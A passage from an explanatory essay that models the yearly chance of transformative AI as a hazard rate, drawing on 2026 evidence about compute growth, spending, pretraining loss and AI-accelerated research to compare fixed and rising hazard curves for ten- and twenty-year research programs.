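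Faster growth in effective compute raises the yearly hazard even if r stays constant. If r is 0.14 per order of magnitude, the yearly hazard is 0.04 when effective compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and 0.14 when it grows by one. The forecast from Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model, which based its threshold on the brain as Cotra had, moved earlier for a similar reason. Its median was 2040 when he built it. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with the new data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

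### A worked example

The last row of the table is worth following year by year. Suppose the forecaster's belief is that normal curve, centered 5 orders of magnitude ahead with a standard deviation of 2.5. The curve puts about 2.3% of its probability at or below today's level. Since today's systems have not crossed the threshold, the forecaster removes that part and divides the rest by 0.977, so that

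S(T) = Φ((5 − x(T))/2.5) / 0.977,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, which is about the recent pace according to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. After five years, x is 5, and the chance that transformative AI has not arrived, S(5), is 0.5/0.977, or 51%. After ten years, x is 10, two standard deviations above the center, and that chance is 2%.

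Suppose instead that growth drops to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year after year five. That is still 26% a year, but each further order of magnitude takes a decade.

| Year | Yearly chance, steady growth | S, steady growth | Yearly chance, growth slows after year 5 | S, growth slows after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| 3 | 11% | 81% | 11% | 81% |
| 5 | 24% | 51% | 24% | 51% |
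| 6 | 31% | 35% | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 2% | 4% | 43% |
| 20 | 91% | about 0% | 5% | 28% |

The slowdown returns the yearly chance to about its first-year level. In the first year, developers covered a wide range where the threshold was unlikely to be, whereas in the sixth they cover a very small range where it is quite likely to be. The hazard per order of magnitude stays high after the slowdown and keeps rising, so the yearly chance would jump back up immediately if growth recovered.

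The 2% figure for ten years of steady growth depends on how confident the forecaster is about the threshold. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 2.5, S(5) would be 59% and S(10) would be 19%. A forecaster who puts the threshold 5 orders of magnitude ahead, but with wide uncertainty, should be much less sure that the ten-year program will be too late.

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* makes a similar prediction about a real-world slowdown. Better AI has required exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, and at current rates bottlenecks are likely to begin around 2030. The article's simplified conclusion is that either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows significantly.

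Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of computation spent on experiments. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. In the example, a slowdown in compute would therefore reduce both parts of g, not just the part from larger training runs. This finding assumes that AI cannot keep speeding up progress in its own software without more compute. If it can, effective compute might keep rising quickly after the supply of chips levels off.

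### Davidson's researcher-year and compute trials

Starting from the same beliefs each time, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years as trials, 8% when he counted research labor, and 15% when he counted compute.

A researcher-year trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. If the field grows at a steady exponential rate, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson used 4.3% a year as the typical growth rate for research, based on the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based mainly on the growth in published papers. At 11%, the total doubles in about 6.6 years instead of 16.5, so a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field.

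The 64 years up to the end of 2020 count as 159 failed trials, and the next 16 years bring 40 more trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the update rule from the last section gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The chance only doubles, even though there are 2.5 times as many future trials, because faster growth also raises the number of past failures.

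For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare compute with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is 5.5 halvings in a period when total research on AI roughly doubled, which he rounded to five doublings of compute for each doubling of research. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in compute counts as much as about 11 years of typical research.

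From 1956 to 2020, the price of computation fell by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest training run rose from an assumed $1 to the $4.6 million spent on GPT-3. Together these changes increased the compute for the largest run by 17.7 orders of magnitude, which counts as about 193 failed trials. Davidson expected the price to fall by another 2 orders of magnitude by 2036. If spending on the largest run reached $100 million by then, there would be about 37 more trials and a 7% chance of AGI, while $100 billion would mean about 69 more trials and a 12% chance. The average of the two chances is a little under 10%.

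The rest of the rise to 15% comes mostly from leaving out early failures. Davidson also used three methods based on biology. Two of them start counting failures only from when developers first used 10^21 operations on a system, which he estimates is what it takes to run a human brain for two weeks. These methods assume nobody could have built AGI with less, so the decades of failure before that point are not evidence of how hard it is. GPT-3 used only two or three orders of magnitude more operations than this, so few failures counted as evidence that AGI is hard to build.

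One of those two methods uses the flat belief from 10^21 to 10^41 operations and sets aside 20% in case AGI needs more. It gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 with $100 million of spending and 29% with $100 billion, the highest figures of the four methods. Davidson thought this model suited people who were confident that AGI would arrive before compute reached 10^41 operations better than his own update rule did. That number is Cotra's estimate of all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution.

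AI spending has grown faster than Davidson assumed. His final weighted estimate, also 8%, assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. An older Epoch AI projection showed the largest runs passing $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

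A company's total spending is much larger than the cost of its biggest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs for released models. Even so, a $1 billion run would use only a fortieth of Anthropic's annual spending at the latest rate. Davidson's $100 billion case now looks like the better guide to his compute trials, and in that case his four methods averaged 20%. That figure doesn't account for anything known about what AI systems can do.

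### Feedback from AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project's model uses that evidence. It bases the threshold on trends in AI performance instead of comparisons with the brain, and it allows for AI speeding up the growth of effective compute. Its first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

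At first, the effective compute needed for this milestone was set by extrapolating the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of coding task, timed by how long people take, that an AI completes about half the time. But it was never clear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

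They gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In a simplified calculation, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure, though. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4, but employees may well overestimate. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to about September 2027.

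All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people guessed the inputs for each. They acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

The full model then simulates the path to each milestone. Developers' effective compute depends on how much computation they use for training and on software efficiency, which improves as human researchers and AI systems run experiments. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding and gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Both speed up research, so software efficiency and effective compute grow faster. After the Automated Coder, the next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers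 unnecessary, followed by several grades of superintelligence. The simulation is run many times with different inputs, and S(T) for a milestone is the share of runs that have not reached it by year T.

Whether the feedback makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Write A for software efficiency and R for research effort. In a standard growth equation,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R,

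where β measures how much harder each further improvement gets. Software efficiency then grows at the rate R/A^β. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, growth is only a tenth as fast once algorithms are ten times as efficient. But suppose better software also raises research effort, in proportion to A^m. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−β), so progress speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

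If m is greater than β, g(t) rises with effective compute, and the yearly hazard can rise steeply even when every order of magnitude carries the same chance. Shortages of computation for experiments slow this rise, and so do training delays, since a software improvement helps only once developers have trained a model with it. A revision in August 2026 added that training delay, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

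The feedback is also where the modelers' choices have mattered most. Between April and December 2025, their median forecast for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, mainly because they changed how they modeled the automation of AI research and less because of new evidence about AI. A forecaster should therefore be more cautious about the later milestones, and Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on arrival dates.

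METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a much simpler version of the model, reaches broadly similar conclusions. Its two main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks. These correspond to the pace of growth and the position of the threshold, the two factors in the hazard rate. The uncertainty about algorithmic progress is very large. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, METR expects software to be between a thousand and a hundred million times as efficient by 2035. That range of 5 orders of magnitude is as large as the whole distance to the center of the belief in the worked example.

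Effective compute may be too simple a measure. Researchers compare the efficiency of two algorithms by how much compute each needs to reach the same capability on some test, and a different test may give a different answer. The AI Futures Project has called the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website now shows a combined benchmark score by default. But in the model, that score is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so switching to it does not solve the problem.

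The simulation also mainly tracks the ability to do AI research, and its authors call the conversion to general capabilities very rough. A funder who takes a hazard rate from it still has to allow for the gap between its milestones and transformative AI.

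## Evidence that the yearly chance is rising, and reasons it may later fall

In a threshold model, the yearly hazard rises only if growth in effective compute speeds up or the threshold is getting close. Figures on chips and spending in 2026 mostly show rapid growth. The evidence that growth has sped up comes from the performance of AI systems and an outside investigation of one leading company.

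### Compute, algorithms and spending

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the evidence recorded in July, Wiblin says the world's supply of computation for AI is tripling every year. Epoch AI, one of his sources, gives a doubling time of seven months, which is equivalent to growing by a factor of 3.3, or half an order of magnitude, each year.

The largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. Training runs can grow faster than the total supply only while they take up a rising share of it, so the faster rate can't last indefinitely.

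Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so the same paper infers it from METR's time horizon. It estimates how much of the horizon's growth extra compute could explain and attributes the rest to algorithms. This gives a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training data for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their runs were tiny by industry standards, and some improvements help only at large scale, so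 leading developers may well have gained more. Both estimates stop in 2025, so neither can show whether algorithms have improved faster in 2026.

Capital spending on AI is still rising steeply. In July, Wiblin estimated that the AI sector's capital spending for 2026 would be perhaps $600 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four spent about $410 billion in 2025.

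### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

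*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. They relate the loss L to effective compute C by a power law,

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b),

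where L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and a and b are positive constants. If C grows at a steady exponential rate g, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction every year. The yearly fall in loss is proportional to g × (L − L₀), so it gets smaller as the gap narrows. For the loss to fall seven times faster instead, g would have to be more than seven times as high as before.

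Effective compute probably sped up by much less than that. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During those years OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. Even ordinary progress looks like a huge acceleration after such a flat period.

In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the curve started flat because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its 2026 models then benefited from two years of research and unused computing power all at once. If that is right, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.05 a year or about twice the early rate, is a better guide than either line. OpenAI's test sample was also small, and Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve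 is a measurement artifact, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

Even an accurate loss curve measures what AI can do only indirectly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve and noted that loss doesn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

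In 2026 the mismatch runs the other way, because OpenAI's loss began improving faster but two broad capability indexes show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the METR research note that reports this. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The loss figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026, but weak evidence of how much closer transformative AI has come.

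### Anthropic's pace of progress

METR had much better access at Anthropic, where a small team examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees over eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to.

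The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

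METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. From the 80% figure, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

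Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public data also fit a less dramatic explanation. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024 and still in use, that Anthropic may have got its boost from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled when it introduced them in 2024, before AI agents could help much with research, while Anthropic's doubled in late 2025.

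Epoch AI's data fit the first half of that account. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), refitted METR's data points for Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched them quite well.

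If the speedup is a sudden jump, it moves effective compute ahead by some months, so the hazard is high during the jump and then drops back. If reasoning models caused a lasting change of pace, the hazard stays higher than before, but the change gives no reason to expect further acceleration. If AI assistance is the main cause, better AI should speed up the next round of research, and growth in effective compute could keep accelerating. METR saw unpublished evidence and favored this last explanation for most of the current speedup, though its 80% figure is still a guess about a single company.

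### From faster progress to a higher hazard

If Anthropic's rate of progress in effective compute has doubled, and the hazard per order of magnitude is unchanged, Anthropic's contribution to the yearly hazard has also doubled. But METR measured benchmark scores, not effective compute. Converting one to the other is simple only if scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The AI Futures Project assumes this in its model, but nobody has established it.

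Benchmarks also over-represent the kinds of work that AI companies train their systems to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This machine-learning test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

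METR's time horizons have a similar limitation, since they cover cleanly specified technical work. Wiblin reported that their doubling time fell from seven months to four after mid-2024, and by July 2026 the best systems had reached the top of METR's scale. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks AI completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at a third and never succeeds at another third, however many times it tries.

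The supply of chips is fairly well measured, and faster progress on checkable tasks is well supported. The evidence on how much AI contributes to research speed comes mainly from one investigation. The step from capability to transformative AI has the weakest support. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to transformative AI, so whether that threshold is near remains a matter of judgment.

### If compute growth slows

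The case for a later fall in the hazard begins with compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, treats METR's time horizon Y as a function of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve when researchers spend computation, E, on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

As in the last section's growth equation, β is for ideas getting harder to find, while λ measures how much extra experiments help. After a transition that the authors expect to be short, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate, then

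growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% increase in effective compute. The authors inferred that γ was constant because horizons and compute had both grown at steady exponential rates since 2019. It follows that the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

They tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in horizon. If γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log compute should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had balanced its size against its training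 data. The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

The authors did not consider this decisive. There were only two families, and the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models.

The projections use OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. Completing them 80% of the time would come seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches them after more years of slow growth. If the leveling off in the test data is real, the delays grow further, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% reliability.

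Two later findings fit the model poorly. Horizons no longer grow at the steady rate from which the model was derived. METR also found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is consistent with the model only if experimental compute grew faster.

Labor is the most likely missing factor. When the paper includes human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, not 50%, assuming research staff grows at OpenAI's rate of about 60% a year. If AI systems can do the researchers' work, the supply of labor could grow far faster, and a compute slowdown would matter less. The paper assumes that runaway progress won't happen, so the delays it projects aren't evidence against runaway progress.

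### Chips, money and power

Chips currently look like the tightest limit. The cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but between December 2025 and July 2026, the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half. Wiblin attributed the rise to demand growing faster than the supply of chips, since the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year.

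The supply of AI computation can grow faster than the supply of these machines for a while, as manufacturers switch capacity from other products to AI chips. Once they have switched all they can, growth depends on more machines and better chips. As a rough illustration, suppose the number of machines grows by 20% a year and the computation each one produces grows by 43%, which is equivalent to a 30% fall in cost. The supply of computation would then grow 1.7-fold a year, or 0.23 orders of magnitude, which is about half the current rate.

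Money will also become a limit if spending keeps rising at its present pace. The four companies' capital spending is growing about 1.8-fold a year, and four more years at that rate would bring it to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US GDP. Investors will fund such growth only if revenue keeps up, and Wiblin estimated that $600 billion of data centers would need to bring in about $600 billion a year.

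According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. More recently, OpenAI's annualized revenue has hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

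Power supply also causes delays. The largest training systems planned for 2028 to 2030 may draw about two gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Much larger systems require new power plants and grid connections, which take years to build.

None of this has slowed investment yet. But the faster companies spend now, the sooner they will exhaust the growth from larger budgets and from taking over existing chip production. The estimate by 80,000 Hours that bottlenecks will begin around 2030 still looks reasonable.

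### The dispute over runaway acceleration

A shortage of chips would matter much less if AI could improve its own algorithms quickly enough. Toby Ord finds it credible that such self-improvement could lead to runaway acceleration, but he thinks it probably won't. He explained why in July 2026 in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

One reason the yearly chance may later fall is that AI has automated coding first, and coding may not be what holds research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice important conceptual problems and invent new kinds of systems. Ord thinks that how far AI can speed up its own development depends on how much of that work is hill climbing, a long series of small improvements. Current AI may manage hill climbing, but as of July it had not shown that it could produce the kind of rare, fundamental ideas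 that led to neural networks. Even if AI replaced every human research skill, progress might level off as problems became more complex or research reached fundamental limits.

He also pointed out that recent advances are concentrated in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and reward success. Most other work has no such check. For example, an AI using the same method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

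AI already seems to be making Anthropic's progress much faster, even though METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This argument doesn't depend on rare ideas, because hill climbing is enough if each improvement speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find.

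Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is less reassuring than it could be because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later training of existing models could produce an automated researcher without better pretraining.

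Ord's remarks on creativity, made in July, are also dated, because AI has since made major advances in mathematics. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a similar burst of discoveries in training algorithms could begin as early as 2027, which would weaken Ord's case considerably. But a computer can check a proof, whereas the only sure test of a new training method may be an expensive training run.

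Some algorithms bring large benefits only when developers use a great deal of compute. This counts against runaway progress, because part of what looks like better software depends on more chips. Davidson (2026) accepts this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so its growth can't inflate the measurements much.

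One year of faster progress can't settle the dispute, since a single change of pace is compatible with both runaway growth and a new plateau. A second doubling without faster growth in compute would be much stronger evidence for compounding. The researchers' forecasts are also closer than their arguments suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

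### The hazard curves that remain plausible

The yearly chance of transformative AI has probably risen since 2024 and will probably keep rising for the next few years. It could then continue to rise until transformative AI arrives. We should expect that if automated research compounds, but it could happen even without compounding if the chips and data centers that companies are already building are enough to reach the threshold.

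Otherwise, the yearly chance is likely to peak and then fall. Slower growth in compute would lower it directly, and forecasters would also learn from the fact that so much investment had failed to produce transformative AI. Ord suggested that if scaling has not delivered extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be needed.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that scaling up current methods is enough. If it is, transformative AI has a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If it isn't, transformative AI requires a breakthrough, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. If 2035 ends without transformative AI, the probability that a breakthrough is needed rises from 30% to 78%. Even if scaling still has a 30% yearly chance of success in the cases where it can work, the overall chance of transformative AI in 2036 is only about 8%.

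Governments or companies could also deliberately lower the yearly chance, but it might spike after a temporary limit ends. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a limit applies only to the models companies train, researchers will keep discovering better algorithms that nobody is yet allowed to use. Once the limit ends, developers could apply several years of these discoveries at once.

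## The two models compared over ten and twenty years

A forecast with a rising hazard rate can match a fixed-rate forecast on today's hazard rate, the median arrival date, or the average wait, but not on all three. How bad the rising rate looks for slow research depends largely on which of these the two forecasts share. The hazard rates and program lengths below are illustrative.

### The same hazard rate today

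Suppose the hazard rate today is 5% a year. If it never changes, S(T) = exp(−0.05T), which is 61% after ten years and 37% after twenty. These are close to the earlier figures for a yearly chance of 5%.

Now suppose the hazard rate starts at 5% but grows continuously by 10% a year:

h(t) = 0.05 × exp(0.1t).

It reaches 14% after ten years and 37% after twenty. The cumulative hazard is

H(T) = 0.5 × (exp(0.1T) − 1),

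or 0.86 after ten years and 3.19 after twenty, so survival is 42% and 4%. This is a Gompertz curve. Because its hazard grows exponentially, actuaries widely use it for human lifetimes, according to the probability site Random Services.

| Yearly growth of the hazard rate | S(10) | S(20) | Median arrival, years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 13.9 |
| 5% | 52% | 18% | 10.5 |
| 10% | 42% | 4% | 8.7 |
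| 20% | 20% | about 0% | 6.6 |

Adding a few percentage points to the growth rate of the yearly chance hardly matters next year but makes a large difference by year twenty. None of these growth rates is extreme. In the threshold example, where effective compute grew steadily, the yearly chance rose from 3% to 24% in four years.

Rising hazards look worse for research of any length in this comparison because both hazard rates start at the same level. The growing rate is higher at every later date, so its survival probability is lower. Growth of 10% also shortens the median arrival time from 13.9 years to 8.7. Moving from the first row to the third therefore shortens the timeline as well as changing the shape of the curve.

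### The same median arrival date

To see what the shape does by itself, fix the median at ten years. A constant hazard rate must then be (ln 2)/10, or 6.9% a year, and

S(T) = 2^(−T/10).

For the rising model, let the hazard rate start at zero and grow in proportion to time. With the same median,

h(t) = 0.0139 × t, and S(T) = 2^(−(T/10)²).

The rising model is a Weibull curve with shape 2. A Weibull curve with median m has the form S(T) = 2^(−(T/m)^k), where k is the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. With a shape of 2, the hazard equals the fixed rate in year five, and is twice that rate in year ten and four times that rate in year twenty.

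The last column of the table shows a Gompertz curve with the same median and a hazard rate that starts at 4% and grows 10% a year. A starting rate of 4% is more plausible for late 2026 than a rate of zero.

| Years from now | S, fixed rate | S, rising in proportion to time | S, growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 84% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 35% | 21% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 6% | 8% |
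| 30 | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a rising one now raises the five-year program's chance, leaves the ten-year program's unchanged and cuts the twenty-year program's to about a quarter or a third. The two rising curves have different formulas and starting points but give similar figures for twenty years. At thirty years, one figure is four times the other, but both are too low for the difference to affect planning.

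Matching the average wait gives a third answer. If the average is ten years, the fixed hazard rate is 10% a year, and survival is 37% over ten years and 14% over twenty. The Weibull curve with shape 2 and the same average gives 46% and 4%. The ten-year program is therefore more likely to finish before transformative AI arrives under the rising hazard than under the fixed one. Under the fixed rate, the small chance of a very late arrival raises the average, so the median wait is only seven years.

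Sengupta and Das (2016), in *Sharp Bounds on DMRL and IMRL Classes of Life Distributions*, prove a general version for dates up to the average wait. Survival up to that date is at least as high as under a fixed rate with the same average wait, for a class of curves that includes all those whose hazard rate never falls. For a while after that date, survival can be higher or lower than under the fixed rate. A formula in *Extreme-case Range Value-at-Risk under Increasing Failure Rate* (2025) implies that survival at twice the average wait can be as high as 20%, compared with 14% under the fixed rate. To reach 20%, the hazard rate would have to stay at 8% for twenty years, and transformative AI would then have to be certain to arrive immediately.

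In the 1960s, engineers tested batches of parts by running them until some had failed. Barlow and Proschan (1966), in *Exponential Life Test Procedures when the Distribution has Monotone Failure Rate*, examined how tests that assume a constant failure rate perform if the true rate rises with age. Tests of average life tended to pass parts that fell short of the goal. Tests of an early percentile, such as the age by which 5% of parts have failed, tended to err on the safe side. If the failure rate starts low, few parts fail early in a test, and the constant-rate formula overestimates their average life. A forecaster who fits a fixed rate to a few quiet years of AI progress will similarly overestimate the average wait for transformative AI if the hazard is rising.

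Forecasters usually publish a median, so that is the natural thing to match, and the rest of this section keeps it at ten years.

### Why the curves cross at the median

The pattern in the table holds for every hazard rate that never falls. If m is the median, then

S(T) ≥ 2^(−T/m) before the median, and S(T) ≤ 2^(−T/m) after it.

The proof uses the average hazard rate up to year T, which is H(T)/T. If the hazard rate never falls, each new year's rate is at least as high as any earlier year's, so including it cannot lower the average.

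At the median, H(m) = ln 2, so the average hazard is (ln 2)/m. At any earlier date, the average is at most that high:

H(T)/T ≤ (ln 2)/m, so H(T) ≤ (T/m) × ln 2, and S(T) = exp(−H(T)) ≥ 2^(−T/m).

At any later date the average is at least (ln 2)/m, and all the inequalities turn round.

Barlow and Gupta (1964), in *Nonparametric Life Test Sampling Plans*, used an equivalent fact to work out how many parts an engineer must test without knowing the exact shape of the failure curve. The argument works for any percentile. If two forecasters give transformative AI a 25% chance by the same date, their curves cross at that date instead.

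The result is also easy to see by plotting survival on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. A fixed hazard rate gives a straight line, and a rising one gives a line that bends downward. Two such lines can cross at most twice. *Bounds on Densities and Hazard Rates* (Barlow and Marshall, 1964) uses this fact in several proofs. Here the lines meet today, when survival is 100%, and again at the median, so the rising hazard's curve stays below the straight line after the median.

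If the median is ten years and the hazard never falls, S(20), the chance that transformative AI has not arrived within twenty years, can be anything from zero to 25%. A fixed rate gives 25%, so it is the most favorable case for the twenty-year program.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the opposite result, for task length instead of years. Ord had suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found shape parameters of about 0.6, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If a constant-rate model is matched to the task length at which agents succeed half the time, agents do worse than it predicts on shorter tasks and better on longer ones. With a shape of 0.6, they succeed at about 35% of tasks twice that length, compared with 25% under a constant rate.

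A log-logistic curve fitted the same data slightly better than the Weibull, but their estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time differ by a factor of twenty. Curves that fit about equally well around the middle can be very far apart at the ends, and a forecaster of AI has much less data than Hamilton did.

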